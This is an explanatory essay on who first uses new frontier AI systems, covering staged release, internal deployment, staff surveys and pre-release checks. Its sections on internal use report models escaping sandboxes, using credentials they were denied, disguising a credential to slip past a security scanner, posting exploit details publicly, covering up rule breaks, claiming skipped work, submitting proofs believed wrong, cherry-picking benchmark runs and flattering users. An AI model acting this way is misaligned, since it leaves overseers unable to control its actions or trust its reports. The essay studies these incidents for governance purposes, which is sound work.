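# The first users of a new AGI system: who gets access, how they shape judgement, and how access is governed

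## Who the first users are and how access widens

The developer's own staff are the first to use a new AI system. Outside testers, government agencies and chosen companies usually follow, before the public gets access. For ordinary software, this period is mostly for quality control. It matters more for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. This section covers who first uses a system that may be AGI and why the order of access matters.

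Whether a given system counts as AGI will probably remain uncertain for some time, because nobody has an agreed test. OpenAI defines AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", a higher standard than matching skilled people. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Two months later, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yann LeCun were arguing over whether a mathematical result counted as superintelligence, and NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) noted that neither term has a universally agreed threshold. The people with early access are therefore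 also the first who can form a view on whether a system qualifies. What is known about these users comes from frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of general capability at their time, so applying it to AGI is extrapolation.

The order in which groups get access matters because a developer decides whether to admit the next group partly on what the last one saw. Once a system is public, outsiders notice problems and companies often respond. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) find no such outside check on use within the company, although choices made there shape what the public gets later. OpenAI has argued for widening access gradually, so that people and institutions have time to understand the technology and regulate it. The same statement calls for access to AGI to be "widely and fairly shared", and the two aims conflict during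 the early stages.

### What the terms cover

First users are the people and organisations that use a new system before it is generally available. Internal deployment means making a system available for use only within the organisation that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, uses nearly the same definition, but other definitions differ in whom and what they include. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) includes a definition from Meta that covers only Meta personnel and another that leaves room for a few outside experts. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) counts even a publicly released model as "internal use" if staff run it with wider access or weaker filters. Under the narrow definition used here, outside testers are first users,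 but their access does not count as internal deployment.

Privileged access is the permission and ability to use a system before others can. Stix and colleagues coined the phrase for groups inside a company, which might be the whole staff, a few teams or only the chief executive. In footnotes they extend it to government partners and outside testers, and here it covers all first users. They also expect an internal model's users to include AI systems. Privileged application is what those with access do with the system. It ranges from getting help with a query to handing over whole projects. Stix and colleagues are most concerned about people using the system to build its successor.

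Staged release means widening access in steps, with a decision between steps. The access gap is the time between one group's first use of a system and its availability to another group, so a single system has several. Some gaps last beyond launch day. People in the EU waited 71 days longer than Americans for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, according to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, though developers in both places could build on the model from the same date. A company can also announce a system before the public can try it, as Google did with Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026, to the irritation of Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #192*.

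### The usual order of access

The training team has the system before it is finished. Its members work with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes automatic tests that the company built to compare checkpoints on safety during training. Teams may also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with harmful requests as readily as with harmless ones. Delaney and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for such snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview. The team itself has written any documentation that exists at this point. It decides whether to keep training and which version colleagues should get.

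More of the company's staff get access next, typically to a later version, with safeguards that may be looser than the public's. Outsiders can rarely tell how much looser. In *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked companies how they manage the risks of internal deployment. The possible answers ranged from the same risk management as for external deployment to no formal requirements. The survey also asked whether companies log what staff do with a model and limit helpful-only versions to people with a research need. After staff have used the system, the company decides whether it is ready for outsiders, and sometimes it isn't. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. During limited, monitored use inside the company, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing evaluations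 had missed. OpenAI paused access and wrote new evaluations.

Independent evaluators are outside bodies that test a developer's system or its safeguards. They may receive an early version with few safeguards, a nearly finished one, or both, and the choice affects what they can find. OpenAI's outside experts struggled to get the relevant behaviour from GPT-4's raw base model, so the company based its analysis on an early version that followed instructions and on the launch version. The time evaluators have also matters. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release. The developer then judges what it must fix before launch and whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards.

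Government testers may work during the same weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft were giving the US government early access before a June 2026 executive order asked for it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, which cites the New York Times. OpenAI also briefed officials on what GPT-5.6 could do. When such testing is voluntary, the developer formally decides on release, though officials can press for changes to that decision.

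Early-access partners are outside organisations that may use a system for their own work before general release. They get a version close to the final product, sometimes for a stated purpose such as security work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*, citing Bloomberg, reports that GPT-5.6 had about 20 such partners, who could access the model through Amazon's cloud service. Partners show the developer what the system is good for. GPT-4's launch partners told OpenAI that they found it easier to build applications on than GPT-3.5. After this stage, the developer decides when and how widely to release the system.

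Paying customers usually get the finished version with its safeguards on, and a system card in which the developer publicly describes the model's abilities and risks. ChatGPT Plus subscribers had GPT-4 by April 2023, and OpenAI hoped to extend it to more people, according to *Our approach to AI safety* (2023). How customers behave then helps the company decide which safeguards to tighten and how fast to add users.

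The public gets access last, through either a hosted service that the developer runs or the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. A developer can withdraw a hosted service but cannot recall weights once they are out. Anthropic shut off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for everyone in June 2026 after the US government ordered it to exclude foreign nationals, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*. Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman (2023) uses this episode in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* to show how a leak can defeat a staged release.

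Few systems follow this order exactly. Steps overlap, and outside experts may start before most staff have heard of a model. Some systems never complete the sequence. Meta kept TestGen-LLM for its own work on Instagram and Facebook, and Safe Superintelligence, which says its one product will be a safe superintelligence, may release nothing before then. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected public release. One participant thought companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models trained on its outputs. Others noted that companies also have reasons to release their models, since they need revenue and like to boast. These are the guesses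 of a small group, but if the half who expected internal use are right, the systems that matter most could skip the last steps of the sequence.

### GPT-2 and GPT-4

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. The smallest had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size). OpenAI released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that spreading the releases over nine months gave OpenAI time to study each size and use the findings to decide about the next.

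OpenAI released GPT-2 to the public in successively larger versions. In most later staged releases, the model stays much the same and the audience grows. GPT-2's release partly followed this pattern too, because OpenAI gave four universities and research centres early access to the full model. Each signed a non-commercial agreement, used a secure interface, or did both. A group at Cornell studied whether readers believed the model's text, and one at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. Teams at the universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and on detecting machine-written text.

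These partners' findings influenced OpenAI's decision, sometimes towards caution and sometimes towards release. In August OpenAI reported the Cornell finding that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, and said that such results made it more cautious. By November the Cornell group had credibility scores for three model sizes: 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. Because the largest scored only slightly higher than the one below it, OpenAI became more inclined to release it. The Middlebury group had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI went ahead because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

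It is doubtful that the delay protected anyone. MIT Technology Review reported that summer that some researchers thought it a sensible precaution and others a publicity stunt. OpenAI adopted the name "staged release" only in May, months after it first withheld the model. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times the size of the largest version. The delay was useful for research, but it kept the ability out of other hands only briefly. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that motivated actors could reproduce the results whether or not OpenAI released anything.

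GPT-4's long gap came before its announcement. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Stix and colleagues describe it as "available internally for 6 months", which has become the standard example of a long internal period. OpenAI describes the period a little differently. Its system card refers to six months of "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration", and elsewhere it mentions six months of post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a finished model responds. These accounts don't establish how many employees could use GPT-4 or what they used it for.

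OpenAI also gave outside experts access before release. It began recruiting them in August 2022, the month training ended, and eventually worked with more than 50. They tried an early version with minimal safeguards, then versions whose safeguards were still being developed. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the launch might affect competition between AI developers. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the pressure to race, but OpenAI released the model without that delay.

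Delaney and colleagues think that internal periods have become shorter since then, and they cite GPT-5's three weeks. But they acknowledge in a footnote that three weeks is how long METR had the model, and that OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview is firmer. An early version was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April.

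Early access changed in 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing and did not plan to offer it to the public, because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. In June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of US-based partners at the government's request, but objected to making this the long-term default.

The first users of a new system can now get it months before others, who may never get it at all, and the developer no longer always chooses these users alone. This raises three questions: how first users affect the developer's judgement of its own system, what they gain from using it while others cannot, and who is allowed to choose them.

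## First use inside the company that built the system

Before staff use a new model, the company has to decide who gets access, what safeguards apply, and how much of its own code and computing power the model may use. Until recently, outsiders could mostly only guess how companies made these choices. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues called their own comparison of internal and public systems speculative, and much of what they described was what a company could do. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a detailed account of a model that misbehaved while their own staff were using it. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, but they are unflattering, which makes them easier to believe. They also show which of the 2025 expectations have come true.

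### Which staff get the model

A company could give a new model to everyone who works there. Stix and colleagues point out that this would include people with very different expertise, and perhaps contractors, depending on their contracts and confidentiality agreements. Their discussion of narrower access implies a trade-off that they don't state. When the whole staff uses the model, more people can see what it does and what their colleagues do with it, but more people can also misuse it.

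The company could instead give access only to teams chosen for their expertise, seniority or security clearance. Fewer people would then have unchecked access, which lowers the risk without removing it. But the rest of the company would know less about what the model can do, how dangerous it is and what those teams use it for.

The narrowest option is to give only a few leaders access to the model. Stix and colleagues imagine versions that include the board, exclude it, or limit access to the chief executive. Only a handful of people can then use the model and know what it can do. If strict confidentiality agreements bind them, almost nobody can hold them to account, which is one reason secret internal use raises worries about concentration of power.

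AI systems can also be users. In 2025 most users of internal models were people or narrow AI tools, but Stix and colleagues expected advanced systems to use them more and more, with or without a person watching. They also allow for the possibility of a model with no human users at all. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* adds that when one system decides which others to call on, the combination can behave in ways that none of them would alone. Having AI systems as users also loses the main benefit of wide access, since there may be no colleague to notice that something is odd.

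Stix and colleagues could not tell whether companies widen access in steps among their own staff, as they often do with customers. Anthropic has done so at least once, first limiting Claude Mythos Preview to a small testing group and then opening it to widespread internal use, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). OpenAI kept the long-running model it described in July 2026 in limited internal use throughout. Many users are already AI systems. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) were working on Anthropic's busiest internal platform at any given time. No public account describes a company giving access only to its leaders, though a company that did so would have little reason to announce it.

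### How the internal version can differ

Before a company sells a model, it usually trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds filters and limits the tools the model can use. For internal use, the company can leave out any of these safeguards. Researchers have good reason to want "helpful-only" versions without refusals, because when a model refuses a dangerous task, they learn little about whether it could have done the task. Anthropic used such a version of Mythos Preview in some of its analyses of catastrophic risk.

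Safeguards often make a model less useful, so staff with deadlines may prefer fewer of them. A bad answer also does less harm to the company's reputation with customers when only an employee sees it. Stix and colleagues therefore expected internal safeguards to be weaker than public ones, but they had no direct evidence of this.

Staff may also be able to edit the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before each request. Customers normally can't change the developer's system prompt. An employee with that access might tell the model to favour the employee's own interests, and colleagues using the model might not realise. Stix and colleagues describe a partly similar case in a public product, xAI's chatbot Grok 3, which at one point had an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They also say that some companies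 appear to let staff retrain copies of a model for their own purposes. These copies are hard to keep track of, and an employee may build on a colleague's faulty copy without checking it.

Internal use may differ most from public use in what the model is allowed to access. A chatbot on a public website can't change the code on its developer's servers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes internal research systems that might read a company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs. Stix and colleagues went further, and thought a model could end up with permission to change its own weights, its training or the tools used to oversee it, or those of its successor. They saw the choice of permissions as strategic. A model with access to more of the company's systems can do harder work, but the company has more trouble keeping track of what it does.

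There was no public evidence about these permissions in April 2025. There is some now, and it supports the milder half of what Stix and colleagues expected. Anthropic's staff ran Mythos Preview in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, including in an automatic mode where software decides which actions to block. Because the model seemed reliable, Anthropic often gave it wider permissions and less human supervision than earlier models. Staff still worked with it in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), withheld some passwords and keys from it, and held its weights on separate systems with stricter security. The evidence from Mythos Preview doesn't support the free access to its own weights or training that Stix and colleagues also imagined.

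### Checks before staff get access

Anthropic used to let staff work with a new snapshot of a model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Early signs of strong abilities in Mythos Preview worried the company, so it first kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team investigated whether the model might damage the company's systems. A year earlier, Stix and colleagues had recommended testing models before internal use.

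The team came from the company's alignment group (which studies whether models behave as intended), its interpretability group (which studies their inner workings) and its security group. Anthropic describes roughly a dozen sets of tests that ran in parallel. In one, an automated auditor put the model through many simulated situations. The team also ran a variant of this audit after damping the internal activity linked to recognising a test, since a model may behave better when it recognises one. In another, the team replayed a week of real coding requests from staff and watched how the model responded, without letting it act on live systems. Other tests checked whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities and whether it could evade safeguards. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

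The model refused to help with either theft, even under pressure, and the team found no sign that it was consistently pursuing goals of its own. However, it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without alerting a monitor. It sometimes claimed to have done steps it had skipped, and in difficult mathematics it handed in proofs that Anthropic thinks it had recognised as wrong. The team combined its findings into a single recommendation to go ahead, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block.

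The review missed the worst problems, which appeared only later, when staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic gives several reasons. The automated auditor struggled to fake very long sessions convincingly, and the worst behaviour was so rare that the team would have needed a huge number of transcripts to see it. The one-day deadline also pushed people to look for the most blatant failures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the review an important detail that others overlooked, and notes how hard it was to test the long sessions that most worried the company.

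Another of Anthropic's reasons will be harder to address with more time or better tools. Limiting the model to a few testers protected the company, but a few testers could not produce the variety of situations that the whole staff would. They therefore could not find out what giving everyone the model would do.

Anthropic now describes the exercise as a coarse check for acute dangers. It still thinks the check was worth doing and plans to repeat it on future models, with rehearsals on earlier snapshots and more tests inside the tools that staff use. That assessment seems fair for a first attempt. The review would probably have caught a model that readily agreed to steal its own weights, and Anthropic had no separate stage for catching such a model before February 2026.

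### How problems come to light

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions. The model's system card describes several, some from deliberate tests and others from ordinary work. When asked to stop one evaluation that was no longer useful, the model shut down every similar evaluation running at the company, despite warnings to be careful. It put one user's internal code on a public website, which the user hadn't wanted. In several cases it obtained login details that staff had chosen not to give it. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, it broke a rule and then tried to cover this up.

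In the best-known incident, a simulated user in a test told the model to break out of a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The model did both, and the researcher found out when the email arrived unexpectedly. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being told to. Anthropic is fairly confident that in all of these cases the model was using unacceptable means to finish its assigned task and had no hidden aim.

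Anthropic's staff told colleagues when the model behaved strangely. Their most common complaint about the final version was that it kept pushing at a task when it should have stopped and waited for a person. Anthropic also learned much from software that checked records of the model's work afterwards. The software found rare cases where the model had put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open, and Anthropic added new filters in response. It also found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses, and clear dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002%. These rates cover only what the software recognised as misbehaviour, and even behaviour this rare will occur when a company runs a model millions of times.

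A small pilot with outside partners revealed no serious incidents. In this case, the company's own staff, who used the model more and trusted it with more, found problems that the early outside users did not.

Anthropic concedes that it didn't know how risky the early versions of Mythos Preview were when it gave them to staff. This was partly because the model scored better than its predecessors on nearly every measure of good behaviour. The company compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who can put clients in more danger than a novice would by taking them up harder climbs. Staff gave the model harder jobs and watched it less closely, so its rare mistakes did more damage.

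OpenAI had a similar surprise with the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that earlier models tended to give up and return to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, staff had it work on a public contest for training a small language model quickly and told it to share its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The contest's instructions asked entrants to post results publicly. The model followed the contest's instructions instead of the staff's, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, and published its work.

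In another case the model found that other systems had stored private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to retrieve them. When a security scanner stopped it, the model disguised a login credential so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it. It explained what it was doing in its comments to the user. OpenAI's existing controls mostly judged one action at a time, and here each step could look acceptable even though no one would have approved the whole sequence. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* had raised a related concern in January, that no single checkpoint can capture the risk from a system that calls on other systems and changes the code they depend on.

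After pausing internal access, OpenAI trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long sessions, which it had been bad at. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue. To test the new safeguards, staff replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI restored limited access. As of 20 July, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion in several weeks of renewed use.

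OpenAI doesn't say how many incidents there were or how long the pause lasted, and it tested the monitor on situations it already knew about. It rated everything the monitor missed as low severity, but that seems too low for one of the misses, a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command failed only because it timed out.

OpenAI takes the episode as support for releasing models in steps, because limited use exposed failures that its tests had missed and gave it time to respond. The argument has considerable merit, but limited access didn't keep the model's work inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the contest entry, yet other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of them during an outside evaluation. A faster way to train a small model harmed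 nobody, but something more dangerous could have spread the same way.

OpenAI has since put more stress on the danger of internal work, writing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It pointed to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "critical" level for cyberattack skills in OpenAI's safety policy. In a blog post in early September, OpenAI said it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face's systems, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. If these risks do grow with capability, monitored use by staff will become a more dangerous way to discover what a model does, and a company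 may not be able to count on noticing problems with an AGI-level system in time.

### Using the model to build its successor

Staff use new models for all kinds of work, but AI companies have a special interest in using them for AI research. Stix and colleagues thought models might one day replace whole teams in this research. If a model helps build a better one, the better one can then be used for the next round, and people may understand less of what is going on with each round.

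Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes the first part of this path in the company's own work. From 2021 to 2023, its staff wrote their code themselves. Over the next two years, they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied in the results. From 2025, they had coding agents that could write and edit entire files.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. The term comes from a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to work with no person involved. Raj explains that AI "leads" when it can do most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. One level down, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of the work under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels, so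 "collaborates" was still much more common than "leads". Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that would require a system that finds a problem, works out what to do about it, builds and tests a solution, and puts it into use without anyone's help.

Claude also made the ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents of July 2026 and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude examined how staff did each kind of task and how much they relied on AI, and then a separate Claude model assigned the level. Using a separate model guards against some errors, but two versions of Claude may well miss the same things. Because the task list starts from July's work, it could also leave out things that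 people did by hand in February and had since stopped doing.

The exact figure of 26% therefore deserves some caution. The increase itself is more certain, because modest rating errors would not turn a small change into a jump from under 1% to a quarter. The figure also measures who carries out the work, not how fast research advances. A task that Claude leads may be routine, and the person supervising it may have made the one decision that mattered. Ghaffary notes that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its employees, and they could check the ratings against what staff do.

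The same figures give some idea of how much people can still supervise. Software checks every action of the 30,000 agents before it takes effect. In August it blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 of the more than a billion decisions Anthropic analysed that month. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 reach a person. Stix and colleagues had warned in 2025 that AI systems might write code faster than people could review it. A year later The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. This means people still review the code, but it also gives the company a reason to have them review less.

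Anthropic also reported that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. The company warns that this measure is a rough guide to how seriously a developer takes safety, because safety research can take a lot of people's time but little computing power.

The claim that software checks every agent applies only to the company's most-used platform. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the risk report the company published in August, has a section on unmonitored, unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources.

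## How first users' impressions enter developers' decisions

People who use a new model for a few days form opinions of it, and some of these opinions reach the managers who decide whether to train it further, restrict it or release it. Staff opinions have had more influence since 2025 because test scores have become less useful. Companies wrote many of their tests to show that a model was still well below some dangerous level of ability. Recent models pass these tests, so the tests can't show that about them, and companies rely more on what staff think of a model after working with it.

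### The path through the company

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, describes how test findings reach the people who decide on safeguards. Teams responsible for biology, cybersecurity and other risks test the model and write a report on what they find. Another team, called Alignment Stress Testing, reviews the report and writes a critique of it. Both documents go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy. These two people decide which safeguards the model needs. Anthropic also discusses the final results with outside experts.

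Staff impressions can enter this process as survey answers, as notes and transcripts from test sessions, or as complaints filed during ordinary work. When Anthropic wanted examples of Claude Mythos Preview's weaknesses, it used Claude to find them in staff reports of problems and write summaries, and people checked the results. A model can also influence how its own test scores are produced. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it, often under time pressure. The company acknowledges that a model with bad aims could exploit this arrangement, though it doesn't think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6.

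First users' impressions can lead a developer to train a model further, as they did when OpenAI's staff saw the company's long-running model evade restrictions. Such impressions can also support a finding about what a model can do, and Anthropic's staff surveys are the best-documented example of this.

### Asking staff whether a model could do a junior researcher's job

For some time, Anthropic's safety policy had a capability threshold called AI R&D-4. A model crossed it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then have to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own aims and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

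Anthropic used to rely on automated research tasks to show that a model was below this threshold. A model that failed tasks a junior researcher handles every day clearly couldn't do the whole job. This argument stopped working with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have shown that the model was below the threshold, but it scored 0.604. Anthropic argued that these short tasks were only part of the job, and turned to its staff for evidence about the rest.

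Eighteen of Anthropic's technical staff, most of them among the company's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research. Anthropic asked them whether it could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher and how much more productive it made them. The company would consider the threshold ruled out if fewer than half said it could automate the role and the median productivity boost was below threefold.

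None of the 18 participants thought that Opus 4.5 had crossed the threshold, though two, with significant caveats, called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher. The median estimate of the productivity improvement was 100%, or double the normal output. The mean was 220%, or 3.2 times normal output, so the model would have missed the productivity criterion if Anthropic had used the mean. Most participants would rather have given up the new model than Claude Code, and Anthropic concluded that Claude Code contributed more to the gain than the model did.

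For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 people and deliberately included some who were not heavy users. It thought heavy users know the model well but may do work that is unusually easy to automate, while other staff have more typical jobs but may not have used the model enough to judge it.

Anthropic also changed the question. It now asked staff whether the model was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months if the company improved its tools and scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it instructions, memory and access to tools. Staff therefore had to judge the model and forecast how much their colleagues could improve its tools and scaffolding. This time Anthropic set no cut-off in advance, saying only that it would expect many positive answers, across most kinds of work, about a model that had crossed the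 threshold.

Eleven of the 16 said that such a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Several of those last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could manage a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. Elsewhere, the system card gives the result as 0 of 16.

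Anthropic had a fair reason to contact these people. But it describes no similar conversations with the 11 who gave the reassuring answer, some of whom might also have misread the question. Following up with just the people who said yes could only lower the number of yes answers. Anthropic published the original answers alongside the revised ones, which is how outsiders know the count changed.

Anthropic writes that its finding rested primarily on the survey of those 16 people, and that the case for ruling the threshold out was weaker than for any earlier model. In one test, Opus 4.6 used an experimental scaffold to make a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. Some other evidence supported the finding. When Anthropic looked at how staff used Claude Code, it found many real tasks that the model had failed and that a junior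 researcher would have found straightforward.

The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, soon objected that Anthropic was using the survey to evaluate its own model, and saw clear potential for groupthink and social pressure among employees. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic inferred from the employees' answers that the model couldn't easily do entry-level research jobs, and from this that the risk of its models automating any kind of research was very low.

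Anthropic had partly prepared for the possibility that its staff were wrong. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later, more capable model, even if the model didn't clearly cross the threshold. It wrote one for Opus 4.6, so if the staff had misjudged that model, the company would still have done much of the work that crossing the threshold required. This seems a sensible way to use a weak measure, though the formal finding still depended on the staff survey.

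Anthropic had rewritten the threshold by the time it assessed Mythos Preview in spring 2026. To meet it, a model now had to be able to replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or to roughly double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic still asked staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Of 18 participants, one thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding.

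Anthropic held no follow-up conversations this time. It wrote that it suspected the numbers would fall if it did, as they had for Opus 4.6. Anthropic thus used the one-sided follow-up from February as a reason to discount positive answers without checking them. The lack of checking mattered less than it would have before, because even 18 positive answers about junior jobs wouldn't have shown that the model could replace senior staff.

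Anthropic also relied less on the survey than it had for Opus 4.6. Its main reason for finding that Mythos Preview fell short was that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and it didn't seem close to replacing them. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement after talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic calls the judgement informed but admits that its basis is hard to show to others, since the model did so well on tasks with clear right answers.

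The company published examples of the model's failures to give outsiders some idea of them. In one, a user asked for a technical tutorial and caught four factual errors in it, some after asking the model to check its facts. The model also told this user that a training run had finished when it hadn't, because it had mistaken the target for the progress so far. In another, the model optimised some code and then ran about 160 more experiments. Most were reruns of identical code to get a lucky measurement, and the model recorded one lucky result as a new best.

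Colleagues would soon criticize a researcher who did this, so the examples support the officer's view. They don't show how often such failures happen, and a model with these faults might still speed up research if it were good enough at some narrow part of the work. Anthropic considered that possibility and thought it unlikely. It also said it was moderately less confident than before that the threshold was out of reach.

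For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic could also cite outside testing by METR, whose findings it described as consistent with its own assessment. Surveys and staff impressions matter less when someone outside the company has tested the same model.

### The testers who thought GPT-4o was off

OpenAI relied on a less formal kind of opinion when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company decided to release the update even though some of its testers had reservations.

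OpenAI reviewed such updates with automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, and with safety tests that mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company informally called "vibe checks". In addition, OpenAI ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with reactions to the old one. Poor results on the main safety tests could block a launch. OpenAI also had some tests for deception and made-up facts, but mostly used them to track progress.

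The automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Managers decided to launch on the basis of the good test results, despite the testers' vague complaint.

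The A/B test results were less reassuring than they looked. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably pushed the model towards agreeing with people. The A/B tests also counted these ratings, so OpenAI was treating approval as evidence that the model was good after training it partly to win approval. The expert testers instead judged whether the model followed OpenAI's published principles.

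A few days of public use settled a question that the review had left open. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about a day.

OpenAI later said the launch was the wrong call. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision. For some updates, it planned to add a stage in which volunteers would try the model and give feedback before launch.

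Managers had reason to hesitate, even though the testers look perceptive in hindsight. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points out that odd models are common during development, and that people who try to work out what is wrong with one can start to doubt their own judgement. It estimates that a company checks on the order of hundreds of signals before a release. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If this happened regularly, ignoring them in April was a more understandable mistake, and letting any such feeling stop a launch would block many launches.

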